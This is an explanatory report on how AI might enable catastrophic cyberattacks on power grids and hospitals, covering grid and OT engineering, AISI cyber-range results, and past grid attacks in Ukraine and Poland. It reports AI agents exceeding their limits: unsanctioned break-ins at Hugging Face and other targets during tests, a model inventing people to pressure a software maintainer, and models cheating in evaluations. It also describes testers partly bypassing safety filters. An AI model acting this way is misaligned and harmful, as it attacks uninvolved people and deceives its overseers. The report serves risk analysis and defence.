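# AI attacks on power grids and hospitals, and what would make one catastrophic

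## How an intrusion could turn into harm

Power grids and hospitals both run on computers, and someone who breaks into those computers can sometimes cut off electricity or medical care. Attackers have managed this with ordinary hacking tools for more than a decade. The newer element is artificial intelligence. Since about 2025 some attackers have handed part of their work, and in a few cases most of it, to large language models running as agents: programs that issue commands, read the results and choose the next command. The worry is that such a system, directed by people or acting outside its instructions, could take part in an attack that kills many people or does damage on the scale of a major disaster. (Laws and company policies put the line for "catastrophic" in different places.)

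Most intrusions fall far short of any such threshold. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. This is in large part because of how the two systems are engineered.

### The power grid

The three main parts of a grid are generation, transmission and distribution. Power plants produce electricity and send it at high voltage along transmission lines, sometimes for hundreds of miles. Substations lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power through towns to a last set of transformers near the customer. The United States has more than 642,000 miles of transmission lines, 6.3 million miles of distribution lines and 145 million customers, according to *Energy Basics*, a primer from NREL, a US government energy laboratory.

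A grid stores very little electricity, so control centres must match production to use from moment to moment. In the United States, more than 60 organisations called balancing authorities do this, each for its own area. They forecast the next day's demand, schedule power plants to meet it and then adjust output continuously as real demand drifts from the forecast. The U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works* explains what happens when they fail. A shortfall in supply lowers the grid's frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles (60 times a second in North America). If the frequency drops too far, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which lowers supply and frequency further and causes more generators to disconnect. This is one form of cascading failure, a blackout that spreads because each piece of equipment that disconnects overloads others.

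Operators have several ways to stop a cascade or recover from one. They keep spare generators running that can raise their output within ten minutes. Power can also reach most places by more than one route, so losing a single line or plant need not cause an outage, according to the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA. If that is not enough, operators "shed load" by ordering utilities to cut off some customers, often in rotation, to keep the rest of the grid running. Utilities typically spare the circuits that feed hospitals. If the whole system goes down, "black start" plants, mostly hydroelectric stations and diesel generators, can start without outside power and bring back the others.

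In February 2021, extreme cold took many Texas power plants offline, and the falling frequency tripped still more. The grid operator ordered load shedding, and utilities cut customers off over three days. No attacker was involved, but the grid could amplify a deliberate disturbance in the same way because it has to stay so close to balance. The disturbance would have to be large enough, or well enough placed, to overwhelm the reserves that operators already hold for ordinary breakdowns.

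### The hospital

A hospital depends on a larger number of smaller systems. Electronic health records list each patient's history and medicines. The laboratory and imaging department send results over the hospital's network, the pharmacy uses it to verify prescriptions, and staff need a working log-in to use any of these systems. Infusion pumps, radiotherapy machines, and the building's heating and ventilation may also connect to the network.

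Outside suppliers provide much of this, and an attack on one supplier can cut off a service to all its customers at once. The American Hospital Association therefore tells hospitals to prepare for 30 days or longer without a critical supplier's technology (*2025 Cybersecurity Year in Review, Part Two*, 2025).

Hospital staff fall back on paper when the network fails. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment, hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026. Doctors lost access to electronic records and wrote by hand. The centre closed all 35 of its clinics and cancelled elective procedures but kept its emergency rooms open (Lyngaas, 2026, *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*, CNN). It also shut down all its IT systems as a precaution, so the attackers did not directly cause all of the disruption to patients.

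A hospital that loses its electronic records can work on paper for a while. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, asked 284 buyers of cybersecurity for European hospitals whether their hospitals could operate safely without core access to electronic records. 59% were confident they could for 24 hours, 32% for 48 hours and 14% for 72 hours, according to ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care*. The survey collected the opinions of people who buy security products and did not measure what happened to patients. Still, it seems right that the danger grows with time, because unreconciled medication lists and late laboratory results accumulate each day.

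Hospitals also depend on electricity, which has its own backups. At Ras Al Khaimah Hospital in the United Arab Emirates, for example, backup power takes over critical systems instantly and emergency generators start automatically, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). Such equipment keeps ventilators running for as long as the fuel lasts, but it doesn't restore records that attackers have locked. A blackout also reaches further than an attack on one hospital network because it affects every hospital in the area, and patients' homes, at the same time.

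### Office IT and operational technology

How much harm an intruder can do depends on which computers they reach. Office IT handles email, billing and documents. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. A typical example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves.

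The 2023 "Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security" from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how OT differs from office IT. Office computers last three to five years, and staff can easily restart or update them. OT components typically last 10 to 15 years, may run software that the vendor no longer supports, and often cannot go offline without days or weeks of planning. Many lack basic features such as encryption or password protection. IT staff mainly protect data, while OT engineers put human safety first and keeping the process running second.

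Old OT can be easy to interfere with once an attacker reaches it, but reaching it is harder, at least at a well-run utility. NIST recommends that operators put firewalls or one-way gateways between the office and control networks and give staff separate accounts for each, so that a password stolen from the billing department doesn't work in the control room. In *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake writes that an attacker inside a utility's business network still has to find a way across, work out which control systems matter and develop the means to disable them. He thought this would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise. The paper uses data from 2016, before attackers had capable language models, and it is not yet clear how much AI shortens the planning.

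One intrusion that used AI stopped at this barrier. *AI in the Breach*, by the OT security company Dragos, reports that an unidentified attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Inside its office network, Claude identified a system connected to the plant's controls as a potentially critical target and looked for a path to it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker compromised any operational system, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

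The barrier has gaps. NIST notes that OT increasingly uses standard operating systems and network connections, which leaves it less isolated than it once was. Some operators connect PLCs directly to the internet, where an attacker can reach them without going through the office network. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against poorly protected PLCs in the energy, water and agriculture industries, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

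The separation between IT and OT protects hospitals much less. Hospitals have OT too, in their ventilation and some of their devices, but records, test results and prescriptions sit on ordinary IT. An attacker who reaches only the IT network may already have access to the systems patients depend on. In Mississippi, losing IT was enough to close the clinics.

### Four stages from entry to lasting harm

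An incident has to get through four stages before it can do harm on a large scale:

1. Entry: the attacker gets into some computer at the utility, the hospital or one of their suppliers.
2. Reach: from there the attacker gets to a system on which power or care depends. For a grid this usually means crossing from IT to OT; for a hospital it may only mean finding the records server.
3. Loss of power or care: the attacker has to turn access into an interruption, and protective equipment, spare capacity or staff working by hand may prevent one.
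4. Duration: the interruption has to outlast the batteries, the generator fuel and the paper forms.

An intrusion can stop at any of these steps. The Mexican attacker got in but did not reach the controls. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers cut off power, but operators went back to manual control, which Knake credits with limiting the effects. He adds that most experts expected US operators to find the same switch difficult. An intrusion that ends before it interrupts power or care is a contained incident. One that interrupts an essential service or hurts people is a serious incident, and it becomes catastrophic only if it passes a stated threshold of deaths, injuries or damage.

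Each stage depends on the one before, so the chances of getting through them multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of the three stages after entry. One intrusion in a thousand would then end in a long interruption. If AI doubled the attacker's chances at all three stages, that would rise to eight in a thousand, but if it doubled them only for reach, it would rise to two in a thousand. An AI system that is very good at getting into networks may therefore change the overall risk less than its test scores suggest, unless it also helps with the later stages.

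The number of attempts matters as well. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate yearly damage from four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely all the steps of an attack are to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In seven of the nine kinds of attack they modelled, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, because the numbers rest on the judgement of a small group of experts and on language models playing the part of experts. The four factors are still useful for reasoning about risk. If one intrusion in a thousand causes a long interruption, ten intrusions a year will probably cause none, while a thousand would cause one a year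 on average.

### People, days and harm per day

The size of the harm comes down to three quantities:

total harm = people affected × days × harm per person per day

The first two together give a count of person-days. One person-day is one person without power for one day, so a blackout that affects a million people for a day and one that affects 100,000 people for ten days both come to a million person-days. (Utilities usually count customers, meaning metered accounts, and one account often serves several people.)

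*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI policy institute GovAI, estimates that a grid attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 each. The report also estimates that this would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. If disruption here means person-days, the largest recorded attack caused roughly 70,000.

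Harm per person-day is the least settled of the three quantities. Knake says the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States affected 50 million people for four days and cost $4 billion to $10 billion. That is $20 to $50 per person-day, well below van der Merwe's figure, though four days is better read as an upper limit, and a shorter outage would mean a higher cost per person-day. Money is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. A day without power may only spoil food in one household but kill someone in another who depends on an electric breathing machine. The tenth day is probably worse than the first, because fuel runs out and improvised fixes stop working. Of the two blackouts of a million person-days above, the longer one therefore looks worse, although a wider blackout leaves fewer unaffected neighbours to send help.

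The same multiplication applies to an attack on a hospital network, with patients who lose or wait for care in place of people without power.

### Three kinds of AI involvement

None of these quantities depends on who or what carried out the attack. AI involvement needs its own description, and three terms cover it.

In an AI-assisted attack, people run the attack and use AI for some of the work, such as writing code. The intrusion at the Mexican water utility is an example.

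In an AI-conducted attack, AI agents carry out most of the steps towards a goal set by people. In September 2025, a group with likely links to China divided an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations into small tasks and had Claude perform them, according to the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

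An unsanctioned AI attack is an intrusion that an AI agent makes without anyone's instruction or permission. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The evaluation organisation METR reported the intrusion that August.

The line between AI-assisted and AI-conducted attacks is blurry. Claude identified the Mexican utility's control link independently, but the case counts as assisted here because the published accounts describe models supporting a human attacker's work. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review from early 2026, draws a similar distinction between assisting and executing. It found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That finding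 looks dated after the Hugging Face break-in several months later.

Whether a person directed an attack or an AI acted alone matters for both insurance and prevention. Carolina Daantje of the insurance broker Willis said that 40% of its policy wordings had required a person to be behind an attack, and that cover now has to include attacks by AI alone (El Español, *Los ciberataques crecen un 24% en lo que va de año*, 2026). For prevention, having AI models refuse criminals' requests does not stop an agent that attacks without being asked.

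How severe an event is and how much AI was involved are separate questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike led hospitals to cancel surgeries and caused over $5 billion in damage, though no attacker or AI system was behind it. The National reports that in November 2026 a technical fault at Microsoft left hundreds of British hospitals and GP surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information. An AI system did most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, which sought data from technology, financial, chemical and government organisations and caused no known loss of power. An event could pass a catastrophic threshold with very little AI involvement. An AI agent acting on nobody's orders could also cause little harm if, for example, it got into a utility's mail server, found nothing useful and lost access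 the same afternoon.

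## What AI systems have done in tests and in real networks

Much of the public evidence on how far an AI system can carry an attack by itself comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, sometimes before release. AISI gives models narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. It also tests them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must combine many such steps to reach a goal. This is closer to what a real attacker does.

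The best models can now complete most of the narrow tasks. No model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded the trend. It is hard to tell by how much, because the task set has nothing hard enough to show where Mythos Preview would start to fail. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

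### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

The ranges are more relevant to grids and hospitals. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's office network of about 20 computers across four sub-networks. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and The Decoder says the range covers the control technology found in power plants and factories. It includes ordinary IT sections as well as OT, so it comes closer than "The Last Ones" to reproducing the barrier between IT and OT that protects a well-run utility.

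In both ranges, the model starts with a foothold inside the network and a stated objective. It then works without human help until it finishes or runs out of budget, which AISI sets at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The table shows how many attempts each model completed. The figures come from AISI's posts and, for Claude Mythos 5, from AISI's findings that Anthropic included in the system card, the safety document it published with the model in June 2026.

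| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | not finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not finished |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6 of 10 | not finished |

Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI tested two versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that the earlier version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one was much stronger, which is why published claims about the model conflict. In April 2026 the earlier version became the first model to finish "The Last Ones". It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. No model had finished "Cooling Tower" by then, but the later version did in May, in three of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 5, released in July, finished "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10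 attempts, according to AISI findings in Anthropic's system card, quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the results on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence about which of these models is best. They are much stronger evidence that several models can now complete the whole test unaided, which none could at the start of 2026.

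The "Cooling Tower" results are harder to interpret. When the earlier Mythos Preview failed, it got stuck in the IT sections, which is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Mythos 5 passed two of the seven OT milestones. It is odd that a newer model with equal scores elsewhere did worse here than its predecessor. Luck could explain some of this. If the two models were equally good and each had ten attempts, there would be about a one in five chance that all three successes went to the same model. AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5, which may have been weaker than the final one. AISI draws no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack OT, and that seems right. One model has completed the task, but none has yet been shown to do so reliably.

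### What a range leaves out

Of the four stages from entry to lasting harm, these ranges mainly test reach. They give the model its entry at the start, and they provide little evidence about duration. They also differ from real networks, and some of those differences raise the model's results while others lower them.

The largest difference between the test ranges and real networks is probably that the ranges have no active defenders. The ranges record suspicious activity, but nobody responds to it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Both make attacks easier than they would be on a defended network. This advantage may be slightly smaller than it appears, because a model might act more stealthily if detection had consequences.

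AISI has started to measure the effect of defences with another range, "Doing Life", which resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic protections such as anti-virus software on every computer. As of June 2026, these protections had kept every model from finishing, but the furthest attempts reached step 21 of 23, and Mythos 5 got that far more consistently than the others. The range still had no human defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report comparing AI agents with human hackers, argues that useful tests now need defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests cost far more to build, according to the report, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

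Because ranges lack defenders, their success rates also may not hold for repeated attacks on a real utility. A model that finishes a range in 30% of attempts would finish at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. In a range, the attacker can start again on the same network. A real utility that notices the first attempt may change its passwords or disconnect the affected machines, which would make a second attempt harder.

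The ranges also leave out unfamiliar equipment and networks with no route to the target. Experts build each range around a path from the starting point to the goal, so a persistent model always has one to find. A utility that has properly separated its control network may offer no such path, or may run 15-year-old controllers that behave differently from anything in the model's training data. These differences also make the range results look better than real performance would be. On the other hand, AISI plants weaknesses that are common in practice, including outdated software and reused passwords, and a large organisation has many more machines where these mistakes can occur than a 20-machine range does.

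The test also leaves out the physical consequences of an attack. Finishing "Cooling Tower" means reaching a goal in a simulation, which does not show whether protective equipment at a real plant would have limited the damage, whether operators would have taken over by hand, or how long repairs would have taken. The simulation also covers only one site, while a very large blackout would probably require an attacker to coordinate attacks on many. A 30% success rate on this range therefore does not mean a 30% chance of causing an outage.

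Some features of the tests make the models look less capable than they are. Performance was still improving when the models reached the 100-million-token limit, and an attacker with more money could allow more tokens. The models also worked alone, whereas a criminal gang could step in when a model got stuck, and a three-minute hint from a specialist might save it many hours of work.

Purpose-built tools help too. Anthropic describes an experiment in which PNNL, a US government laboratory, gave Claude ready-made tools and had it imitate attacks on a working model of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack this way took three hours instead of several weeks. The experiment had a defensive purpose and specialists had written the tools beforehand, so an attacker without them wouldn't necessarily save as much time. The result still suggests that AISI's tests on its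 ranges, which used models without such tools, understate what a skilled team could do with AI.

AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inflates the scores when testers miss it.

The net effect of these biases depends on the target. The range results probably overstate what a current model could do alone against a utility with a guarded, well-separated control network. They may be fairly accurate for a small hospital or water company with old software and nobody watching the alarms. AISI's own judgement covers only the second kind of target. It considers Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, weakly secured office networks once it has access to them, and that may be enough for an attack on a hospital.

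### Who can use the strongest models

A model's test score matters less if attackers can't access the model or if it refuses to help them. AISI tests models with the developers' safety filters switched off. Anthropic's ordinary customers get Mythos 5 under another name, Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass suspicious requests to an older, weaker model, so Anthropic considers Fable 5 no more useful for hacking than that older model.

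The filters are good, but people can partly bypass them. AISI's testers took a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders for breaking a similar set of filters on its Opus 4.8 model. About 100,000 attempts produced two successes on individual tasks and no general method. A determined attacker would automate their attempts, which these participants could not do, so the AISI result is probably more informative.

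Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can often remove any refusals the developer trained in. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested by mid-2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full attempt cost an estimated $46, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6.

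If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, open models of similar skill would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and open developers may take longer to match it. AISI and its American counterpart later tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Still, access restrictions look more like a delay than a lasting barrier. Losing them would mostly affect the number of attackers and attempts, two of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' risk model.

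AI companies also rate the cyber risk of their own models. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber-risk tiers, which covers models that still need people to complete large operations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats that family of models as "High" in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", one level higher and a first for its models. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company said it would limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The designation is a serious warning from a company with commercial reasons not to give one, but it is a judgement about general hacking ability and can't replace a test against power equipment.

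### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations without being instructed to, while their developers or testers were trying to measure their skills.

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. In its August investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not meant to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring worked. The intrusion is the clearest evidence so far that large numbers of agents can cooperate against a real target without a human organiser. However, they concentrated on one company, so the incident does not show that agents could coordinate against dozens of separate control systems, each configured differently.

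AISI also had an incident that month, while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and on 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the one-fifth figure shouldn't be taken as a general rate.

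In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services and put attack code on a publicly reachable server, but the setup did not work.

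AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. It contained the incident within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on a vigilant person, with no technical barrier as a backup.

AISI partly blames the setup. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told them how they could and could not use the internet. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI could not establish whether the agents understood that the people and projects they were dealing with were real.

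In a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, a misunderstanding of this sort does seem to have been the cause. Irregular had wrongly told the agents that they had no internet access, and had given a fictional target a name that turned out to belong to a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data. The case matters for hospitals and utilities because the victim had no connection with the test. It only shared the fictional target's name and had a basic security flaw, and plenty of hospitals could have a similar flaw.

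The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). No evidence has emerged that any of these incidents interrupted electricity or patient care. Most would count as contained incidents in the sense used here, although a person who broke into a real company's systems would be committing a crime.

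Whether newer models are more or less inclined to do this seems to depend on the developer. When AISI ran simulations of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, the model completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The AISI and Anthropic figures come from different tests and can't be compared. Anthropic cautions that its test does not predict behaviour in the real world. Because it did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, the only evidence of the improvement for now is the company's own report.

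### People using AI against industrial equipment

Criminals and states can ask an AI system for help, so they don't need an agent that misbehaves. But there is little published evidence of AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment, and it often shows less about AI's contribution than the headlines suggest.

The Mexican water utility is the best documented case. The attacker failed to reach the plant's controls and turned to stealing data elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos found no sign that the attacker had gained even a view of the industrial systems. There is good evidence that AI helped the intruder recognise a valuable target, since Claude picked it out unprompted, but how much this helped can only be inferred. An attacker with experience of water systems would probably have spotted the same machine, while one without that experience might have missed it.

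The US agencies' warning of August 2026 about AI-generated scripts concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are closer to the equipment that matters for a grid. The warning is evidence that people attacking industrial equipment use AI, but it doesn't establish that they needed it. A competent programmer could write a script to interfere with a poorly protected controller without AI. More plausibly, AI lets people without that skill attempt such attacks.

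A report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reaches a similar conclusion. *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) finds that AI has mostly increased the reach and speed of familiar kinds of attack, and it identifies agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input as an emerging trend. In one of its examples, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign, getting into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In another, from June, a group used AI agents to test malicious code against security products until it escaped detection. Neither example involves a power grid or a hospital.

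GAO took these cases from industry reporting and did not investigate them itself. Much of what is publicly known about AI in real attacks also comes from industry, mainly security companies and AI developers. Security companies see many intrusions but also sell protection against them. AI developers have records of what their models did, which are better evidence of AI's role because they show which steps the model took and which the human took. Investigators who have only the victim's computers must often infer AI's role from the finished code, and it is hard to tell whether AI wrote a script or a person wrote it and had AI review it.

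GAO's experts also complained that there are no agreed criteria for measuring the offensive abilities of generative AI, which makes it hard to combine evidence from tests with evidence from real attacks. On test ranges, models complete long attacks that no criminal is known to have delegated to them against a power company. The real attacks that involve AI have mostly succeeded against weak passwords and exposed devices. This gap may partly reflect a delay, since the strongest models were only months old when these reports appeared and their developers restricted access to them. It may also partly reflect that defended networks are harder to attack than ranges. The public evidence can't yet separate the two explanations.

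## Where power grids are vulnerable, and what past attacks did

Many of the weaknesses that governments warn about in power grids take little skill to exploit. They include factory-set passwords, control equipment that anyone on the internet can reach, and maintenance logins that work at dozens of sites. AI can't make logging in with a known password much easier, but it could matter more if it lets one attacker work on many sites at once or helps with the harder steps after entry.

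### Six kinds of weakness

The most direct weakness is a PLC connected straight to the internet, which attackers can reach without first crossing an office network. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US government bodies, describes hackers changing the programs in such controllers and the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. The damage is limited because a PLC usually runs one process at one site. The main fix, putting the controller behind a gateway and firewall, is fairly simple. AI probably saves an attacker little work on any single controller, since a similar campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices before AI agents could do much of this work.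 It may save more when attackers move from one manufacturer's equipment to another's, where AI-generated scripts of the kind US agencies warned about in August 2026 could help.

Attackers can reach the same equipment by a longer route, through links between office and control networks. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from Poland's national computer emergency team, describes an intrusion at a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, and they were particularly interested in industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was involved in both periods. Separating the networks limits this kind of attack, and a long stay gives defenders more chances to notice the intruder. AI could probably save an attacker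 the most work here, by helping to find the machines that matter, as Claude did at the Mexican water utility.

Vendors and maintenance companies also log in to grid equipment remotely. All the Polish wind and solar sites attacked in December 2025 accepted such logins from the internet without a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. CERT Polska says companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may give access to many of them. Attackers can also move between sites over a shared network. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that attackers reached a second heat and power plant from a wind farm, over a private mobile data network that a grid company used to communicate with remote sites. The network let any connected device contact any other, a setting that CERT Polska believes is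 common in other countries.

One safeguard was that Polish distribution companies typically require remote sites to communicate with their control systems over a restricted serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from a hacked wind farm into the company's network. AI does little to make a stolen password easier to use, though it could help an intruder understand an unfamiliar network afterwards.

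Old equipment is harder to fix. A December 2025 study for the European Parliament's industry committee found that many European control systems still run on outdated platforms such as Windows XP, according to the Austrian outlet Kosmo's *Blackout-Alarm*. Replacing them is expensive and can interrupt operations. AI may make more difference in attacks on this equipment, because the best models are good at finding software flaws and the equipment can go unpatched for years, though a model might still fail on an obscure controller. Poor setup also leaves equipment vulnerable. In Poland, attackers relied heavily on factory-set passwords, and operators had not switched on a newer feature that checks whether software updates are genuine. Newer equipment set up the same way would have had some of the same weaknesses.

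Small utilities often lack the staff to deal with these problems. Alexander Fitzsimmons, then acting US undersecretary of energy, said that some municipal utilities serving military bases have one person working on IT (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). In October 2026, an intrusion at a Colorado electric cooperative disrupted its billing and telephone services, and a ransomware group claimed to have stolen data and threatened further disruption (Topping, 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*).

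An attack on a small utility does limited harm because the utility has few customers. Skilled teams therefore used to have little reason to spend months on one. But if an AI agent can do most of the work for the price of its computing, attacking a hundred small utilities may become worthwhile. In July 2026, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the US, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026), though there is no public evidence that it needed AI.

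Wind farms, solar farms and batteries usually have no staff on site. Owners run them remotely, often through the manufacturer's cloud service. An attacker who gets into such a service could disconnect many sites at once, even if each site is small and properly protected. The grid's spare capacity limits the damage. Operators plan for the loss of any one major component, a rule known as N-1. According to Austria's grid operator, as reported by Kosmo, a large blackout would need several unforeseen events close together. This is more reassuring about accidents than about attacks, because an attacker can deliberately cause several failures at once. AI might help an attacker coordinate sites that use different equipment. Where one cloud service controls all the sites, coordination is already easy, and AI would mainly help the attacker break into the service.

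### The record of attacks

The table lists the best-known attacks on electricity systems, along with three smaller or less certain cases from 2025 and 2026. Few of them cut power to customers.

| Attack | Customers who lost power | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 250,000 people | Local distribution, for hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv | One substation, for about an hour |
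| Ukraine, October 2022 | No public count | A substation; duration not public |
| Poland, December 2025: at least 30 wind and solar farms | None | Remote contact; the farms kept generating |
| Poland, December 2025: large heat and power plant | None | Nothing reported; software blocked the attack |
| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat and power plant | None | A turbine and water treatment, briefly |
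| United States, from March 2026: exposed controllers | No public count | Operations at a few victims; duration not public |
| United Kingdom, July 2026: small generator | None reported | The plant, for four days |

The 2015 figure comes from *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. The article mistakenly calls the attack Stuxnet, which was a separate operation against Iran's nuclear programme. Outage figures often count customer accounts, so the number of people affected may have been higher. Accounts of the attack generally say power was back within about six hours. That roughly fits the 70,000 person-days inferred earlier from GovAI's report, or just under seven hours for each of 250,000 people.

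The 2016 attack was technically more ambitious, because the attackers used software written to operate substation equipment, but the outage was shorter. In 2022 Russian hackers cut power at a Ukrainian substation, which the security company Mandiant investigated and confirmed. Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine's infrastructure the same day, so it is hard to say how much the hacking added to Ukrainians' hardship.

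The attacks on Poland came on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that lets the grid company monitor and control each site. They also had enough access to interfere with generation, but according to CERT Polska's analysis, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

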